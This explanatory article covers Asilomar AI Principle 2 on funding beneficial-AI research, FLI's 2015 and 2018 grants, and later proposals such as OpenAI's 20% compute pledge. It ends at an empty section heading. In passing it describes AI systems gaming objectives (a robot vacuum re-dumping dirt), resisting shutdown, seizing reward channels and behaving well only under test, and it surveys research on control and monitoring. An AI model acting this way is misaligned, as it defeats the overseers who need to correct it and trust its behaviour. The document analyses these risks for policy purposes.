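# Asilomar AI Principle 2: Funding Research on Beneficial AI Alongside AI Investment

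## The 2015 research priorities and the grants Elon Musk paid for

Under the second of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, funding for research on the beneficial use of artificial intelligence (AI) should accompany investment in AI. AI researchers and others agreed on the principles in January 2017 at a conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014. By then FLI had spent two years trying the idea on a small scale. In 2015 it circulated a list of research topics, secured a donation from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and chose 37 projects to fund.

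The Future of Life Institute's president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its founders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2015 it ran almost entirely on volunteers. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants, according to its *Finances* page. It now refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outperform people at all mental tasks, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI among them.

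Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and on finding and reducing their dangers. Beneficial-AI research, which the principle names, includes safety research as well as work in economics, law, ethics and social studies on how people use AI. Forecasting which jobs machines will take over, for example, is beneficial-AI research but not safety research. Safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research, because a robot that misreads its instructions less often is both safer and a better product.

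The plan to fund such work took shape in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where FLI gathered 79 people from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for the conference. The organisers barred the press and let nobody share another person's remarks without permission. The programme on the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) page lists sessions on the economic effects of AI, on law and ethics, and on how and when machines might reach human level. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the organising committee, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Musk spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the conjecture that machines able to improve themselves would very quickly surpass human intelligence.

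An open letter followed within a week. Its text is in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped to organise the meeting. The signatories observe that once AI works well enough to sell, even small gains in performance are worth large sums, and the prospect of those sums draws more investment into research. They recommend "expanded research" on making AI robust and beneficial, but they do not say who should pay for it or how much, and they tie nothing to what companies invest. Still, the cycle they describe is a reason to think a separate fund might be necessary, since it rewards performance and has no obvious way of rewarding, say, a study of who is liable when a driverless car crashes. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, and more than 8,600 people by the end of the year.

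### The research agenda

The letter came with a longer document, later published in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which gives examples of research a funder could support. The first examples are economic questions, such as when and in what order machines will take over various jobs, and how that will affect wages. Others are which markets AI could disrupt, including finance and insurance, and whether retraining, tax changes or a basic income would help people who lose work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also doubt that output per head would remain a good guide for policy in a heavily automated economy.

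The research priorities also include concrete questions in law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might still face 20,000 lawsuits, so legal scholars should work out which liability rules would make that safety gain possible. Russell and colleagues also ask how such a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons and enforce the ban. Their proposed criteria for AI policy include whether outsiders can verify compliance and whether a government can enforce the rule, and a rule that set aside a fixed share of AI budgets for safety would have to meet both.

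The computer-science part divides into four problems:

- Verification is the problem of proving that a system has certain formally stated properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity concerns a system that meets its formal requirements and may still behave in ways nobody wanted: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security has no such catchphrase. The question is how to prevent unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system.
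- Control is about keeping meaningful human command of a system once it is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The form of a proof shows the difference between verification and validity. A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The theorem can be correct and the system still harmful, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The article's example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Its designer should have specified how clean the floor must be. No proof will catch this mistake, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which to check ψ.

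Verifying AI software raises extra problems. Programmers have checked a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, against a formal specification, but ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings are fixed and known. A robot's designer only partly knows the surroundings it will act in, and if the robot learns, its behaviour also depends on data the designer has not seen.

The long-term section revisits the same four problems, assuming that AI comes to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification must then cover systems that rewrite themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle here, because a formal system cannot be used in any straightforward way to confirm that another of similar strength is reliable. Under validity, the article recommends work on machines that infer what people want from what they do, because nobody can write human values down in full. Security includes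 building "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody yet trusts. Control is a problem because a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. The article therefore calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction.

Some critics had called this agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues reject the label and argue that AI researchers have a duty to make sure their work has good effects.

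### The comparison with home insurance

Research on driverless cars needed no special defence in 2015, because companies were already building them. The long-term part did need one, since many researchers thought its central supposition far-fetched. The article's defence is short, and one can set it out like this:

1. The probability that researchers will build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks is not negligible.
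2. A non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest outlay, as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance.
3. Therefore a modest outlay on making such AI robust is justified.

The article supports its first premise by citing past confident denials that proved wrong. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A decade of progress in AI has since made the premise hard to dispute.

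The second premise is where the trouble lies. A fire is a loss by definition, whereas the arrival of very capable AI is a loss only if it goes badly. And an insurer is bound by contract to pay after a fire, while a research grant may yield nothing of use. Let *p* be the probability that such AI arrives, *h* the chance that it then causes a catastrophe if nobody does the research, *r* the fraction of that chance which the research removes, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost. On a plain expected-value reckoning the research is worth buying if

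*p* × *h* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

For a fully insured house, *h* and *r* are both close to 1 and can be ignored, but they matter for research. With invented figures of one in ten for both *p* and *h*, and $100 trillion for *L* (on the order of a year's world output), a $7 million programme pays for itself if it removes seven millionths of the danger. That very low bar explains the argument's appeal, but nobody in 2015 had evidence about *r*. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which helped fund FLI's grants, said the most significant risk was that the research might not contribute anything useful, and it thought this was true of the whole field at that stage.

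One reason for buying household insurance also applies to AI. People pay premiums above their expected loss because a fire could ruin them, and an unrecoverable catastrophe is a stronger reason of the same kind. But the comparison doesn't show how much to spend. Because *L* is so large, small changes in *r* move the justified budget from nothing to many billions, so it doesn't follow that the budget should be "modest". It also doesn't settle whether to pay now or later, when researchers will know more about the systems. (FLI later gave $119,670 to an Oxford project that tried to model this trade-off.) Nor does the comparison settle who should pay, since householders insure their own houses, while the people AI might harm are mostly not the people investing in it.

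### The grants as a way of paying

On 15 January 2015, CSER (2015) reported Musk's gift of $10 million to a programme that FLI would run. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason for the gift, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", a view he shared.

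The call for proposals on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page offered about $6 million in a first wave. Applicants sent a short proposal by 1 March, and FLI invited some of them to send a full one by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and then a panel ranked them. Project grants were to run from about $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and grants for new research centres from about $500,000 to $2 million. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads. FLI expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics combined. To be eligible, research had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial "as opposed to the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI also wanted to pay for work that would otherwise go undone, so it generally sought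 projects that were poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory.

Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winners and about $7 million in grants. The exact total is unclear. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the individual awards listed there add up to $6.7 million, and the programme's page gives $6.5 million.

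Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to pay it out evenly, $2 million in each of three years. A one-year project drew only on the first year's $2 million, so every short project the panel approved left money in later years that nobody could use. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to work around this restriction but mainly because its staff had concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It also wanted the field's first formal competition to go well, so that academics who had applied would not lose interest in the subject.

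The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI strategy and policy. Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, for work on aligning a machine's objectives with human values. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Michael Wellman at Michigan received the same amount to study how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets. Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of war at Denver, received $136,918 to study human control over autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb at Stanford received $76,318 to study the economic transition to AI. At the low end, AI Impacts received $49,310, which Grace (2015) explains in *New funding for AI Impacts* would pay for about a year of one part-time researcher, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

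Open Philanthropy criticised grants of that size, among other things. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, which pushed budgets down. Ten of the 32 project grants came in below $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the call. Some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Several considered dropping out because the grants looked too small to justify the work of applying, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but it suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly responsible and might also help explain why deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) was under-represented among the winners. This gap mattered in hindsight because deep learning became the basis of nearly all the leading AI systems.

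Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had implied, and its extra $1.2 million allowed the programme to fund everything that the panel ranked among the strongest. The $105 million that applicants requested is therefore a poor measure of how much good research lacked funding, especially since applicants can ask for any amount. However, the withdrawals suggest that the supply of good proposals depended on the sums on offer, and a fund several times larger might have attracted people whom this one deterred.

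### What the money produced

FLI lists 43 publications from roughly the first year, some of which bear directly on the 2015 agenda. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from Russell's group, treats learning human values as a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. *Safely Interruptible Agents* deals with machines that do not learn to avoid interruption, a small version of the control problem. The grantees also taught courses, including a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI", and contributed to a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The list of publications is generous, though, since it includes technical reports, working papers and one item from 2013, two years before the grants began.

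*April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy a year and a half into the projects, is the nearest thing to an evaluation. It is not independent, because Open Philanthropy had co-funded the grants, and Daniel Dewey, whose judgements it reports, had co-written the research priorities and helped FLI run the competition. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the money. But eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway, and the same may be true of some of the six projects on policy and strategy. Up to 14 of the 37 grants are therefore doubtful by FLI's own standard, which was to fund work that would otherwise go undone. Dewey had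 not examined the projects in depth and expressed low confidence in these judgements.

Open Philanthropy also reviewed the eight or so projects that had fallen below the funding cutoff before it added its money. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Its staff found many of the budgets surprisingly low, averaging around $60,000 a year, which was less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. They had also become more worried that researchers would mention safety in their proposals and then do the work they would have done anyway. Any fund reserved for one kind of research creates this incentive, which grows with the size of the fund. On the positive side, the NSF had consulted Russell on a call for proposals, partly because of the open letter, and he had pressed for wording similar to FLI's.

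Neither FLI nor anyone else seems to have done a final evaluation of the 2015 grants, and it is unknown whether the grants made any AI system safer.

In 2015 FLI planned to put the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift into whichever areas proved most promising. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, announced ten more grants in July 2018, totaling $2 million, and described both rounds as part of the original $10 million. Neither round's announcement accounts for the other roughly $2 million.

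In its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the second Asilomar principle among its aims and narrowed the new round to research relevant to AGI, reasoning that many of the field's newer funders and research groups were concentrating on nearer-term problems. It expected about 70% of the money to go to technical work and said it would not fund or renew existing research programmes presented as new ones. Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received $276,000 for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received the same amount for research on AI governance. The Anh Han at Teesside received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to a safety agreement. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) states that 181 teams applied for a total of $47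 million. FLI could fund about 4% of the amount requested, compared with nearly 7% in the 2015 round.

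## What the 2017 principle says and how it was adopted

The principle that FLI cited in its second grant call is one sentence with four sample questions attached. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has it under the label "Research Funding": "Investments in AI should be accompanied by funding for research" on how to make sure that people use it beneficially. The research is to take in "thorny questions" from computer science and economics, from law and ethics, and from social studies. The sample questions are:

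1. How can people make future AI systems "highly robust", meaning that the systems "do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked"?
2. How can people "grow our prosperity through automation while maintaining people's resources and purpose"?
3. How can they update the law so that it is "more fair and efficient", keeps pace with AI and manages the risks?
4. Which "set of values" should developers align AI with, and what standing should AI systems have in law and ethics?

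The robustness question summarizes most of the computer science in the 2015 agenda. Malfunctions fall under verification, doing what people want under validity, and hacking under security. The question leaves out control, so it doesn't cover how people could correct or switch off a running system.

The question about prosperity comes from the economics part of the agenda. Russell and colleagues had written that "unemployment is not the same as leisure" and asked which kinds of society let people flourish without working, giving ancient aristocrats and present-day citizens of Qatar as examples. The word "purpose" probably comes from there. The principle leaves out forecasts of which jobs would disappear first and the search for a better measure than output per head.

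The legal questions in the 2015 agenda were mostly about particular products, such as driverless cars and autonomous weapons, while the 2017 question is about the legal system as a whole. Weapons and privacy received their own principles, which do not mention research. The question about values changed from the technical problem of how a machine could learn what people want to whose or which values it should have. The 2017 question about the legal and ethical status of AI systems has no counterpart among the legal and ethical questions of 2015.

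The omissions matter less because the words "such as" make the list illustrative. A study of how to keep an off-switch working would still qualify, as would almost any other research on AI in five broad disciplines.

### The drafting and the vote

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a view of how to manage the technology. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first read published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions. They merged overlapping opinions to form a draft set of principles, surveyed the attendees before the meeting, and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small breakout groups reviewed the new list, wrote several more principles, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed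 all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

FLI's account omits the rejected versions and the vote on each principle, so it doesn't show whether anybody proposed a funding principle with a figure in it. Three of the four sample questions closely follow the titles of conference sessions. For instance, the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a session on how to grow prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose". This suggests that the organisers supplied the questions and the attendees changed them little.

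Conn lists about 157 attendees, among them Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google. FLI had held a workshop for the recipients of its 2015 grants in the days before the conference, and many of them stayed on. The voters therefore included several people whose work relied on this kind of funding, as well as executives whose companies might one day have to pay for it. The recipients had an obvious reason to support the principle. The executives could vote yes without committing to anything, so the 90% is weak evidence that anyone was willing to pay.

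FLI then opened the list for signature. GeekWire reported more than 800 names at the launch in late January 2017, and CSER (2017) reported over 1,500 by 31 January. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 1,000 scientists and almost 2,000 other people had signed after six weeks. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) gives more than 3,800 signatures for August 2018. By June 2023, 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others had signed, and FLI's page still lists that total of 5,720.

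A signature covers all 23 principles, so none of these totals measures support for the funding principle alone. That principle seems to have attracted little discussion. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 13 articles on individual principles, and none of their titles is about research funding.

### What "accompanied by" leaves open

The principle is worded in the passive and doesn't specify who should pay for the research. A company could fund it, but so could its investors, a government or a donor like Musk, so a firm could spend nothing and point to FLI's grants. The principle also sets no amount. In the plain sense of the word, a $7 million programme "accompanies" a billion-dollar investment, and so does funding for one graduate student. "Accompanied" does suggest that the two kinds of spending should happen at around the same time, but there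 is no deadline, and a company that built first and paid for research later could still argue that it had complied. Nobody has to publish a budget or admit an auditor, so outsiders couldn't check compliance even if everyone agreed on a sum.

Principle 2 also doesn't define "investments", which might mean research budgets, data centres or the purchase of shares in an AI company, all very different amounts of money. Unlike the 2015 call, it doesn't exclude work that only makes AI more capable, so a company could count ordinary debugging as research on robustness. It also sets no funding level, so people who wanted a firmer commitment had to propose their own. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that in October 2023 leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

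A small difference in wording changes the principle's meaning in a bilingual copy of the *Asilomar AI Principles* on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website. In the Chinese text, "part of the funds" invested in AI should go to research on its beneficial use. This earmarks a share of the investment without stating its size, and the natural reading is that the investor pays it. The English text beside it doesn't support either the earmark or the idea that the investor pays.

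Two later principles on the list come closer to setting an amount. Under Principle 20, people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", because it could bring a profound change in the history of life. Under Principle 21, the risks of AI "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 21 is the more definite of the two, and it uses "must" where Principle 2 uses "should".

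To see what a proportional reading would add, let *I* be investment in AI, and suppose that Principle 2 meant a fixed share *s* of it. The research budget would then be

*R* = *s* × *I*.

Principle 21 ties spending to the danger instead. If *p* is the probability of a harm and *L* the loss it would cause, the expected impact is *p* × *L*, added up over all the harms in question, and mitigation spending would be

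*M* = *k* × Σ(*p* × *L*),

where *k* is the amount spent per dollar of expected loss. Take some invented figures: $10 billion of investment, an expected loss of $50 billion, and 1% for both *s* and *k*. *R* is $100 million and *M* is $500 million. If investment doubles and the danger stays the same, *R* doubles and *M* doesn't move. If researchers discover that the harm is twice as likely as they thought, *M* rises to $1 billion and *R* stays where it was.

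The two sums also cover different things, since mitigation spending includes security guards, monitoring and emergency plans as well as research. Principle 21 still doesn't give a value for *k* or for any *p* or *L*. Its word "commensurate" also doesn't account for how much of the expected loss the spending would prevent, which a sensible budget depends on. A large risk that no amount of money can reduce doesn't justify a large budget, and a smaller risk that a cheap fix would remove may deserve money first.

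Even so, critics can use a proportional standard to ask why a company spends so little relative to its own estimate of the danger. FLI used Principle 20 in roughly this way in March 2023, in its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI quoted the principle in the letter, as *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) points out, and complained that nobody was doing the planning and management it called for. The same complaint would be hard to make under Principle 2, because almost any spending satisfies it.

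### Endorsements by state legislatures

California officially endorsed the principles in 2018. Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) 215 in April. The Assembly adopted it in June, and the Senate did so on 30 August by 39 votes to none, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces the whole list, including the sample questions, and expresses support for it as "guiding values" for AI and public policy on AI. The resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author. The summary entry "Fiscal Committee: no" indicates that no committee needed to examine the cost. FLI called the vote historic but conceded in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

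In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a second resolution, ACR 96. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) has the same operative text as the 2018 resolution and is also marked "no" for the fiscal committee. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 14 August. On 23 August the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stopped, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. Its failure changed little because the 2018 resolution still stood. Also on 23 August, the Legislature finished passing another resolution, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), which committed lawmakers to the principles in the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

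The unanimous votes are less impressive when compared with the fate of bills that would have done more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis of ACR 96, notes that the principles are not legally binding and that no organisation had registered support or opposition. It also lists related bills from the same session, including two that the appropriations committees, which handle spending, had already held back. One would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, and the other would have regulated automated decision tools.

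FLI also testified in Vermont in 2021, while the legislature was considering H.410, a bill on AI in state government. The bill became law the next year. The Vermont General Assembly's *Act No. 132* (2022) summarises the result: a Division of Artificial Intelligence to review the state's own systems, an advisory council, a proposed code of ethics and an inventory of automated decision systems. These are real duties, and more than California took on, but the summary doesn't mention a research fund or what private investors in AI should pay for. Neither state committed any money to the research that Principle 2 describes.

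### The case for a vague principle, and the case against

The principle was worded vaguely so that signatories with different concerns could support it. If all 157 attendees voted, 16 objectors were enough to block a proposal. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, called the effort "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" in an interview with Gizmodo, which Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* excerpts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he was much more worried about job losses than about superhuman machines. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and prepare for that. Both could support research funding because the principle's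 examples ranged from automation to values. Naming a sum would have started an argument over how to divide it, and would have meant asking the executives in the room for their companies' money.

The vagueness of "beneficial" can also prompt useful debate. In *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017), John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, welcomes the word in Principle 1 because it forces people to ask who benefits. Lin objects in the same article that the word means different things to different people and needs a definition. Havens may well be right about a research goal, but under a funding rule somebody has to decide which projects count, and without a definition the funder will decide.

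Bill Hibbard, an AI ethics researcher who attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, saw the same danger in the list as a whole. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he argues that the ambiguities force the public to "trust technology elites" to resolve them reasonably. He refused to sign because the list didn't require developers to disclose what advanced systems are for and how they work. His proposed disclosure requirement covers AI systems, not budgets, but it could naturally extend to a duty to publish spending on beneficial-AI research, which would at least let outsiders see whether there had been any.

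Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, object that the principles are a voluntary commitment full of undefined terms, and they ask who has the right to define them. They also doubt that researchers are free to cooperate as the wording assumes, when profit and national security help to set the research agenda. Their comparison is with nuclear weapons, where states couldn't rely on trust and needed ways of checking on each other. Blue and Hogan add that an invitation-only meeting let the people who develop the technology set the terms of debate about regulating it. (Both critiques put attendance at around 1,000. The true figure was far smaller, which if anything helps their case.)

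The usual reply is that the list was only a beginning, "a work in progress" in the words of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. Blue and Hogan describe a precedent, although they are critical of it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the same Californian conference centre to agree on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Their recommendations were also voluntary, but a year later the US National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave laboratories that wanted its money a reason to comply.

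However, the precedent depends on who provides the funding. A public agency can attach conditions to its grants, but much of the money going into AI in 2017 was the companies' own, which no agency could withhold. Participants in the 1975 meeting and others reviewed its legacy 25 years later and concluded that the model no longer suited even biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had given scientists a stake in the rules they were writing. FLI addressed its own grant call, which cited Principle 2, to researchers who wanted funding, and the companies investing in AI had no need to apply.

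## Proposals to fix the amount, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on developers to work with policymakers on several measures, including "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Unlike Principle 2, this request specifies who should pay, and it leaves out law, ethics and economics. It still gives no amount, and public funding would mean that the companies did not have to pay for the research themselves. The letter also called on developers to refocus their own research on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", among other things, though they already had a commercial reason to improve accuracy. The institute's later retrospective on the letter repeated the request for public funding in equally general terms.

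Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI promised a set percentage of its computing power, a group of researchers asked for a percentage of research budgets, and an economist calculated a percentage of national income.

### One-third of research budgets

The researchers' proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), is the closest to Principle 2. It first appeared in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Stuart Russell, who had helped write the 2015 research agenda. It calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal therefore specifies who should pay and which budgets the share comes from, both of which the principle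 leaves open.

The money would go mainly to nine research problems. Five of them need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers
- making systems behave predictably in unfamiliar situations
- understanding how they work inside
- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations AI will affect
- preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory, such as a system that takes over the channel delivering its training rewards

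The other four would help governments manage the risks or limit the damage if safety measures fail. They are tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system tends to use them, methods of assessing risks to society, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence operations and biological threats.

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can advance capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, whereas these problems need dedicated work and probably won't disappear as systems improve. Since few people have worked on many of them, more research may well make progress. They also concede that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. This is a good argument for spending more than companies and governments do now, but it supports a share of one tenth as well as a share of one third.

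Their evidence about current effort is an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, based on a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an online almanac from the Emerging Technology Observatory. Publication counts are a poor measure of spending because some papers need far more computing power than others, and companies don't publish all their work. The count also depends on what qualifies as safety research.

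Suppose a company spends $2 million on safety and $98 million on the rest of its AI research. To raise safety's share to one-third without cutting anything else, it would have to spend $49 million on safety, almost 25 times as much. FLI's first grant round attracted fewer very strong proposals than expected, and Open Philanthropy later worried that applicants were relabelling work they would have done anyway. A rapid increase of this size would risk both problems.

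Bengio and colleagues describe one-third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but one-third is only half of the remaining two-thirds ($49 million against $98 million in the same figures). The two would be equal only if capabilities research also took a third and something else took the rest, and the article mentions no such category. Perhaps they meant "comparable" loosely. They do not derive the fraction from an estimate of how much danger the money would remove, so it is best read as a judgement about priorities. It can be defended as one, because if the current share really is a few percent, it hardly matters for the next few years whether the ideal is 20% or 40%, and a simple fraction is easier to campaign for than a range.

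It is not easy to check, however. Elsewhere in the article, Bengio and colleagues call on regulators to protect whistleblowers, give outside auditors access to AI systems and monitor the use of supercomputers, but they don't ask companies to publish their research budgets.

The article suggests that governments use prizes and advance market commitments as well as grants. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody develops it. With both tools, the funder pays only for results and so loses little if the research fails, which partly answers the worry that safety research might achieve nothing. But the funder has to define success beforehand. That might be possible for a tool that detects a known kind of cyberattack. It is much harder for a method of making AI "aligned", because a system might behave well in the test and differently afterwards,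 as the article warns.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to find out within four years how to control "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models.

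Compute was a sensible thing to promise because the team could have done very little of its plan without chips, however well its researchers were paid. The team wanted to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more powerful systems. To do this, it planned to use some AI systems to help people judge the output of others, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

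The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The share of computing power shrank even more, since newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year once better hardware is taken into account. At that rate, 20% of the original stock falls to 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. These figures are rough, because the announcement doesn't state how much compute OpenAI had secured, and "secured" might include chips on order. A share of the current budget,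 as Bengio and colleagues proposed, would grow with the company.

The timetable was unclear too. A source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

OpenAI fell well short on any of the more natural readings. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra capacity between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team published one study, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the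 shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike complained publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", so the shortage is hard to doubt, though the sources gave no figure for what the team received. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to secure its compute again every quarter, and the public promise did little to help.

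Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

The Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) released a letter in which five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported. He also maintained that OpenAI had never meant the compute for one team alone. Altman likewise wrote the next day that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

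OpenAI has a point. In its 2023 announcement, it promised the compute to a problem and said that many teams would help solve it. However, the problem was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If all safety efforts count, OpenAI can meet the target partly with work it was already doing, and it might even count work that isn't research. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models requires about 20% extra compute, which is separate from the 20% OpenAI promised. Monitoring is a "safety effort" in the ordinary sense, but it is mitigation spending and would not have provided compute for the experiments Leike's team wanted to run.

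The four years end in July 2027. On the most literal reading, OpenAI has not yet broken its promise, because it could still deliver all the compute at the end. That would serve the original purpose very little, since the team that was meant to use it no longer exists.

### A share of national income

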